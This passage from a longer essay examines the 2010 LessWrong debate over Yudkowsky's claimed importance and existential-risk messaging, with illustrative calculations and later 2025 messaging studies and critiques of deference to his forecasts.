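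The disclaimers that the post's author favoured seemed to offer a way to avoid both silence and bluntness. One commenter liked speakers to admit that they had been slow to accept an idea, because listeners then knew that the speaker had once felt as they did, and the speaker was not placed above them. Such an admission directly addresses the suspicion of status-seeking, and Yudkowsky could have used it without dropping any of his claims.

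Hedging has drawbacks too, however. A programmer in the thread said that non-technical colleagues complained about hearing "maybe" and "probably" too often, as if confidence were a sign of moral fibre. The programmer considered "it'll probably work" an accurate description of how often software works. A careful speaker might lose trust with such colleagues but gain it with the author's fellow mathematicians. A disclaimer that admits the idea is strange without sounding unsure of it would avoid some of this problem, but nobody in the thread tested one on either group.

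### A worked example

An illustrative calculation shows why the two sides could accept most of the same facts and still disagree. All the numbers are invented.

Suppose that 1,000 capable people hear about existential risk, and that 2 percent of them, or 20, would take up the cause unprompted. Suppose also that strange claims lower the rate to 1 percent among 900 of these people but raise it to 8 percent among the other 100, who like such claims.

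| | Without strange claims | With strange claims |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recruits from the 900 | 18 | 9 |
| Recruits from the 100 | 2 | 8 |
| Total, counting everyone equally | 20 | 17 |
| Total, counting each of the 100 double | 22 | 25 |

If everyone counts the same, making the strange claims results in a net loss of three recruits. If each recruit from the receptive group is worth two of the others, it results in a net gain equivalent to three of the others. Making the claims breaks even if a receptive recruit is worth 1.5 of the others, so a fairly small difference in how useful people are can reverse the answer.

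The result is just as sensitive to the other figures. If the claims raised the rate among the 100 to only 5 percent, the weighted total would be 19, lower than the 22 without the claims, even with those recruits counting double. The table also leaves out people who never hear the claims but avoid the subject because of its reputation. Komponisto was evidence that the receptive group existed, and the author's fellow students were evidence that the other group did, but neither showed how large the groups were.

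### Blunt warnings in 2025

The argument from sincerity returned in 2025 in *A Case for Courage, When Speaking of AI Danger*, a LessWrong post by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Soares argued that speakers who sound ashamed of worrying about extinction teach listeners that the worry is shameful, and that they are more likely to get a serious hearing if they treat it as ordinary good sense. The 2010 argument was about whether speakers believed what they said, while Soares was also concerned with those who did but sounded embarrassed.

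In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers whose title states its conclusion about superhuman AI. It reached the *New York Times* bestseller list, and former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke endorsed it, though the newspaper's reviewer, Stephen Marche, compared it to a Scientology manual. Yudkowsky's bluntness evidently no longer kept him from a large audience or respectable supporters. But the book's buyers are self-selected, so its sales can't show how many other people the title put off.

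Experiments can give better evidence, because researchers decide who sees which message. In *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. People read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate social harms, or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophic risks without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more throughout. So warnings of catastrophe did not, on average, turn these readers against the subject. But the study tested headlines, not people making odd claims about their own importance, and it did not measure whether anyone later acted on the risk.

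In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 respondents to see which could move people to act. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and existential risk came last in every demographic group.

The paper gives three psychological reasons for this: people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own experience. Because of the first, the paper argues, the book's title may catch people's attention and then trigger the defences that make them dismiss it. This argument relies on terror management theory, the idea that people reminded of death cling harder to their existing view of the world. Many Labs 4, a large replication project, failed to reproduce one of the theory's classic findings.

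Trippenbach and colleagues also found that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite several prominent warnings, including the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to AI. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, and respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, unemployment and other problems. Yet around 60 percent of people in various polls said they were concerned about losing control of AI. Many people apparently tell pollsters they are worried but then do nothing about it.

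This is roughly the audience Yudkowsky said he could do without. The paper suggests that the existing AI safety community is unusual in being able to respond to messages about death, and that much of the population may be unable to. If so, frank warnings could work better for finding a few committed researchers than for building a mass movement. The message test also compared topics, so it doesn't show whether someone who has already decided to talk about extinction should do so bluntly or carefully. And a message can come last in such a test without reducing people's concern, the harm that the 2010 post alleged.

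None of this can settle what effect Yudkowsky's remarks had in 2010. Since then, ChatGPT has made the general public familiar with AI, and well-known scientists have issued their own warnings. Most people who answered a poll in 2025 had probably never heard of the meteorite remark. One would expect widespread concern about AI whether his frankness brought in the people who later made the case to everyone else, or delayed that concern by several years until people became worried by the technology itself. Nobody recorded how many capable people turned away at the time but would have stayed for a more careful speaker, which one would need to know to tell these explanations apart.

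## Whether Yudkowsky claimed unique importance, and whether such a claim could be justified

The main example in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* is a remark Yudkowsky made in a YouTube video answering readers' questions. One reader asked what would happen to Friendly AI research if he died in a freak meteorite accident. He said that Michael Vassar would take over responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and that a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, would be tasked with recognising "another Eliezer Yudkowsky" if one showed up who could take on the project. He added, "at present I don't know of any other person who could do that".

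Read literally, this is a succession plan for a small research project. Yudkowsky said that he knew of nobody else who could do his job, not that nobody else could, and he did not say that the project would succeed. But he assumed that the project was responsible for the planet's safety, and that his replacement would have to be very like him. Multifoliaterose wrote that people could easily construe this as a claim that Yudkowsky's work had a higher expected value to humanity than virtually anyone else's. That seems a fair reading. Several commenters, however, argued about a much stronger claim, that Yudkowsky was the most important person who had ever lived.

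### The exchange with JRMayne

The commenter JRMayne argued for the stronger reading. In Douglas Adams's *Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* stories, a machine drives people mad by showing them how insignificant they are, but Zaphod Beeblebrox learns from it that he is the most important person in history. JRMayne wrote that Yudkowsky was claiming to be Zaphod, and that this was possible but a very bad bet. JRMayne expected progress in AI to come from a large group of hard-working people, at Google or somewhere similar, who didn't think that only they could do it. JRMayne was right about that, since large companies now build the leading systems.

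Yudkowsky was saddened that people could not tell claims he had made from claims that multifoliaterose said could be read into his remarks. He told multifoliaterose to remember this when next worrying about the public relations of an important cause.

JRMayne answered that the conclusion came from Yudkowsky's own statements, not from the post, and asked which of these he rejected:

1. Friendly AI is the most important project on earth, now and probably ever.
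2. It may decide the fate of an enormous number of beings, so no project in history has mattered more.
3. Yudkowsky is the person most likely to bring it off, and SIAI is the most likely organization because of him.
4. People who disagree with him are either stupid or ignorant of his essays.

JRMayne added that the conclusion did not depend on the last of these. Multifoliaterose encouraged Yudkowsky to settle the matter with a public disclaimer, since Yudkowsky had not yet ruled out the stronger reading. XiXiDu thought it was reasonable, partly because of the meteorite remark, to say Yudkowsky believed he *might* be the most important person in the world.

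Yudkowsky did not go through the list or give the disclaimer. He asked whether people now had to avoid stating any premises that seemed to reasonably imply an absurd conclusion. He also said that political argument has gone wrong when critics insist somebody "must therefore" hold a damaging view which that person has never expressed.

In reply, a commenter who was evidently JRMayne described a prosecutor who says that all heathens should go to jail and that Joe, a mentally disabled man, is a heathen. The commenter asked whether an opponent who said the prosecutor wanted Joe in jail was being unfair just because the prosecutor had never said so. Someone else suggested asking the prosecutor first, in case "heathen" meant only people who had knowingly rejected God.

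JRMayne had more or less done this by asking which premise Yudkowsky rejected. Yudkowsky was right that nobody had quoted him calling himself the most important person in history, and he had no duty to deny everything critics could derive from his views. But his complaint about confusing two claims didn't answer JRMayne, who had not relied on the post's wording. If Yudkowsky thought one of the premises was false, he could have said which. He didn't, so he gave JRMayne no reason to drop the inference.

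The inference has a gap, though. A commenter elsewhere in the thread pointed out that the person most likely to do something may still be unlikely to do it, and gave the example of Einstein, who may have been the best bet to find a unified theory of physics but never found one. Someone else might also solve the problem if the best candidate weren't there. To get from JRMayne's list to "most important person in history", one also has to assume that Yudkowsky would be very hard to replace, which the meteorite remark comes close to stating.

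### How often such claims are true

Multifoliaterose argued that someone who claims to be the most important person alive is many orders of magnitude more likely to be a poser than to be right, and that casual observers were therefore rational to think Yudkowsky was a poser. One reader objected that Yudkowsky had never made the claim, and that plenty of people have an inflated view of their own importance, which helps them get hired.

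An example with invented numbers shows how strong this argument is. Suppose that one person in a million, out of 7 billion, sincerely believes they are the most important person alive. At most one of these 7,000 believers is right, and possibly none, since the most important person alive may not know it. A listener who knows nothing else about a believer should therefore put the chance that they are right at no more than 1 in 7,000, or about 0.014 percent. Now suppose the listener finds evidence that is 100 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Starting from 1 in 7,000, the odds rise from 1:6,999 to 100:6,999, a probability of only about 1.4 percent.

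Somebody who has seen one short video should therefore disbelieve the claim, as multifoliaterose said. But specific evidence can quickly outweigh a low starting probability. A second piece of evidence, as strong as the first and independent of it, would raise the chance to about 59 percent. Most of the 7,000 presumably have no evidence to show a stranger. Yudkowsky had a long written argument about a particular danger, and some outside support. One commenter noted that Nick Bostrom had invited him to write two chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which makes it less likely that he was a crank. It's hard to say how much weight such evidence deserves, and the base rate doesn't help with that, so one has to look at the premises.

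### Whether AI was the most important problem

Multifoliaterose examined the premise about Friendly AI on 17 August, in *Other Existential Risks*. As the author understood it, SIAI claimed that work on AI was the best way for an organization with its resources to prevent a catastrophe, and that no other charity reduced existential risk as cheaply. To support the first claim, SIAI would have had to compare AI quantitatively with other dangers, such as nuclear war, and the author knew of no such comparison.

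Yudkowsky expected superhuman AI to arrive in one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end. The author saw no good reason to believe this, but conceded that AI should come first if it was true. Progress over the past few years has made the forecast more plausible, so the concession now supports Yudkowsky's position more than it seemed to in 2010.

Some people had argued that AI deserved priority because it got so little attention. Multifoliaterose replied that every existential risk got very little attention, and that people may neglect a problem because they know they can't do anything about it. Carl Shulman answered that other risks benefit from the attention people pay to their smaller versions. Researchers work on countermeasures to engineered diseases because an outbreak could kill many people while falling far short of extinction, and most efforts against nuclear war have a similar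 motive. AI was only beginning to get this kind of help, from people worried about military drones. This is a good reason to think that one more researcher would have made more difference in AI than in work on other risks, provided there was something useful to do.

Multifoliaterose also objected to an argument from authority. Yudkowsky had told XiXiDu to read his essays on quantum mechanics and then discuss them with smart friends, who he said would fall far short of LessWrong's standards of rationality. Multifoliaterose took this to mean that people should believe SIAI because its staff were really smart, and gave as a counterexample Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century. In 1970 Grothendieck left his research institute and founded an ecological group because he thought human survival was more urgent than mathematics, but he was hopeless at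 politics. When the French presidential election of 1965 went to a second round, he asked a colleague whether France would no longer have a president.

Several commenters replied that Yudkowsky was claiming to be rational, not brilliant, and that Grothendieck illustrated the difference. This answers the point about Grothendieck but gives outsiders little help in judging Yudkowsky's claim, because unusual rationality is harder to check than mathematical ability, and the test he proposed was how people responded to his own essays.

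*Other Existential Risks* ends with the judgment that SIAI could credibly claim that AI deserved priority, but could not credibly be confident of it.

### Future generations and replaceability

The value of preventing extinction depends on whether future generations count. Under the original post, one commenter assumed a 1 percent chance that unfriendly AI would cause extinction within a century, and that spending $10 million a year would cut this risk by a tenth. The commenter calculated that this would save a million lives for $1 billion, or $1,000 a life, about as good as the most efficient conventional charities. (With 7 billion people alive, the assumptions give 7 million lives, at roughly $140 each.) Someone else objected that the calculation left out the future generations who would never be born.

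If future generations count as much as people alive today, almost anyone who reduces existential risk even slightly does more expected good than almost anyone who works on something else. A good health charity could do as much good if future generations count for nothing. The weaker claim, that Yudkowsky's work had a higher expected value than virtually everyone else's, is less conceited than it sounds, because a person who gives full weight to the future and thinks the research might work should say the same about Shulman, Bostrom and perhaps some of the donors.

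Yudkowsky would stand out from these people only if he was much more likely than they were to solve the problem. When a commenter asked about his qualifications, another cited the time he had spent thinking and writing about the subject, which was considerable, and some influential publications. The questioner accepted this and thought Yudkowsky was probably the most likely person to succeed, but that the whole effort depended too much on him. Nobody in the field had solved a comparable problem, so there was little basis for predicting who would have the necessary insight. Someone replied that Friendly AI was hardly a field yet, because so few people had thought seriously about it, and that this would probably improve within ten years.

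XiXiDu saw little new in Yudkowsky's publications and pointed out that they had not convinced Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher connected with SIAI who had read them. Someone replied that writing can be influential without persuading everyone, or even without being correct.

Shulman had made the separate point that if people need to solve these problems, they will probably start working on them once they become urgent, even if they have never heard of Yudkowsky. So if Yudkowsky had died in 2010, the work would have been delayed but not ended. Another commenter used this point against Yudkowsky a few days later.

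Suppose, again with invented numbers, that only a Friendly AI can prevent extinction, and that the chance of getting one is 2 percent with Yudkowsky and 1.9 percent without him. That difference of 0.1 percentage points amounts to 7 million present lives in expectation, far more than most people will ever save. Yet humanity's prospects would be almost the same if the meteorite hit him. He could therefore be right that his work was enormously valuable and still be wrong to think he was nearly indispensable.

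Many more people now work on making AI safe, as Shulman expected. But some of them took up the subject because of Yudkowsky, so we can't tell from their numbers how many would have done so without him.

### *The Importance of Self-Doubt*

On 19 August, multifoliaterose turned from SIAI's claims to Yudkowsky's view of himself. *The Importance of Self-Doubt* argued that the modern world is too complicated for anyone, however talented, to have good reason to believe they are the most important person in human history, unless they have already visibly and decisively changed humanity's fate. It described anyone who currently held that belief about themselves as suffering from "extreme delusions of grandeur".

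One reader agreed with much of this but would have preferred that the personal parts be emailed to Yudkowsky. The author had hesitated for the same reason, but said Yudkowsky did not appear to be reading the author's private messages.

This time Yudkowsky replied at length. He asked whether the post implied that nobody is ever allowed to believe they are saving the world, and tried to show that such a rule leads to absurd results. At the time, almost nobody was working on a theory of how an AI should reason about modifying itself, which he thought was essential to Friendly AI. If he was right, and could know it, then the few people working on the theory could know that they were extraordinarily important. Under the rule, nobody could know this about themselves, so either the theory was not essential or nobody could know that it was. That would be a conclusion about AI drawn from the psychology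 of deluded people, and Yudkowsky did not think anyone could learn about AI that way.

The argument works against multifoliaterose's rule as written, which allowed no exceptions. The commenter khafra offered a better version, which was that people who believe they are among the most important in the world, and have done nothing visible to show it, are usually wrong. On this version, learning that Yudkowsky belongs to this group should make one much less confident that he is right, though the evidence about AI might still outweigh that consideration. Multifoliaterose endorsed khafra's version and complained that Yudkowsky had not answered it.

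Khafra's version is much more reasonable, but it no longer implies that anyone with such a belief must be deluded. As someone pointed out in one of the first replies to the post, you can't tell whether a person is overconfident about an unlikely achievement without asking whether they have a real chance of it.

Yudkowsky did eventually say some of what his critics wanted to hear. He wrote that success was "not assured". When they put three propositions to him about a hypothetical person who plainly stood for him, he said the probability that all three were true was below 70 percent. He also said that he was not the protagonist, because the world is not a story. He phrased this with a double negative, and commenters discussed whether he had accidentally said the opposite. These statements denied that he was certain, but not that he was important, and a probability of, say, 50 percent would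 still have struck most people as extraordinary. Another commenter recalled him once telling Aubrey de Grey, who researches ageing, that he bet he could solve all of Earth's emergency problems before de Grey cured ageing.

Multifoliaterose then made an overconfident claim too, putting the chance that Yudkowsky would play a critical role in a Friendly AI project at less than one in a billion. Yudkowsky replied that he wished the laws of argument allowed him to declare that multifoliaterose had blown themselves up.

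A third commenter explained why one in a billion was too low. If you are 90 percent sure of the reasoning behind that figure, but think there is a 10 percent chance that a rival estimate of 1 in 10,000 is correct, your overall estimate should be about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher. To hold a probability as low as one in a billion, you have to be almost certain that your reasoning is right. Since the post was about self-doubt, its author should have chosen a less extreme figure.

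### Deference to Yudkowsky since 2022

By 2022, Yudkowsky was well known for his very pessimistic views about AI, and many people gave his opinions special weight. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, argued against giving them this weight. He thought Yudkowsky had an "at best fairly mixed" record of forecasting technological risks and tended to express dramatic views with too much confidence.

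In one of the older examples, from 1999, Yudkowsky was about 20 and expected advanced nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and wipe out humanity by default. A couple of years later he apparently expected his own small team to build a superhuman AI by around 2010. That forecast is better evidence of an inflated view of his own role than the meteorite remark, because he committed to a result and a rough date. Garfinkel found no place where Yudkowsky explained what he had learned from these mistakes, but said he might have missed one.

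Garfinkel also saw good reasons to defer to Yudkowsky, who had probably thought about the subject for longer than anyone and had developed many of the early arguments. He concluded that the bad forecasts at least cancelled these out, so Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers. He still recommended reading the arguments and took the risk from AI extremely seriously.

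Garfinkel chose to describe the negative side of the record, so his examples can't show how often Yudkowsky was right. Yudkowsky was also very young when he made the worst of the mistakes. In a similar argument on LessWrong, one of his defenders said it was bizarre to judge him on forecasts alone, when he had founded a community and been decades ahead on the danger of AI. The other person compared him to Elon Musk, who has done great things but makes extreme predictions. These views are compatible, because Yudkowsky may well have mattered a great deal by getting people to work on the problem early, whether or not his forecasts were good. That partly supports the high opinion he held in 2010 of his own work, but it is much weaker evidence that he knows how likely AI is to kill everyone.

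The same disagreement resurfaced in 2025 after *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was published. Critics complained that Yudkowsky and Soares had defended a very confident title with parables, analogies and a long story about a fictional AI called Sable, instead of the evidence readers might have expected. One reply was that arguments about this danger have to rely on logic, because AI's worst behaviour may not show up in advance. If so, readers who can't judge the logic themselves must rely mostly on the authors' past judgment, which makes Yudkowsky's old forecasts more relevant to them.
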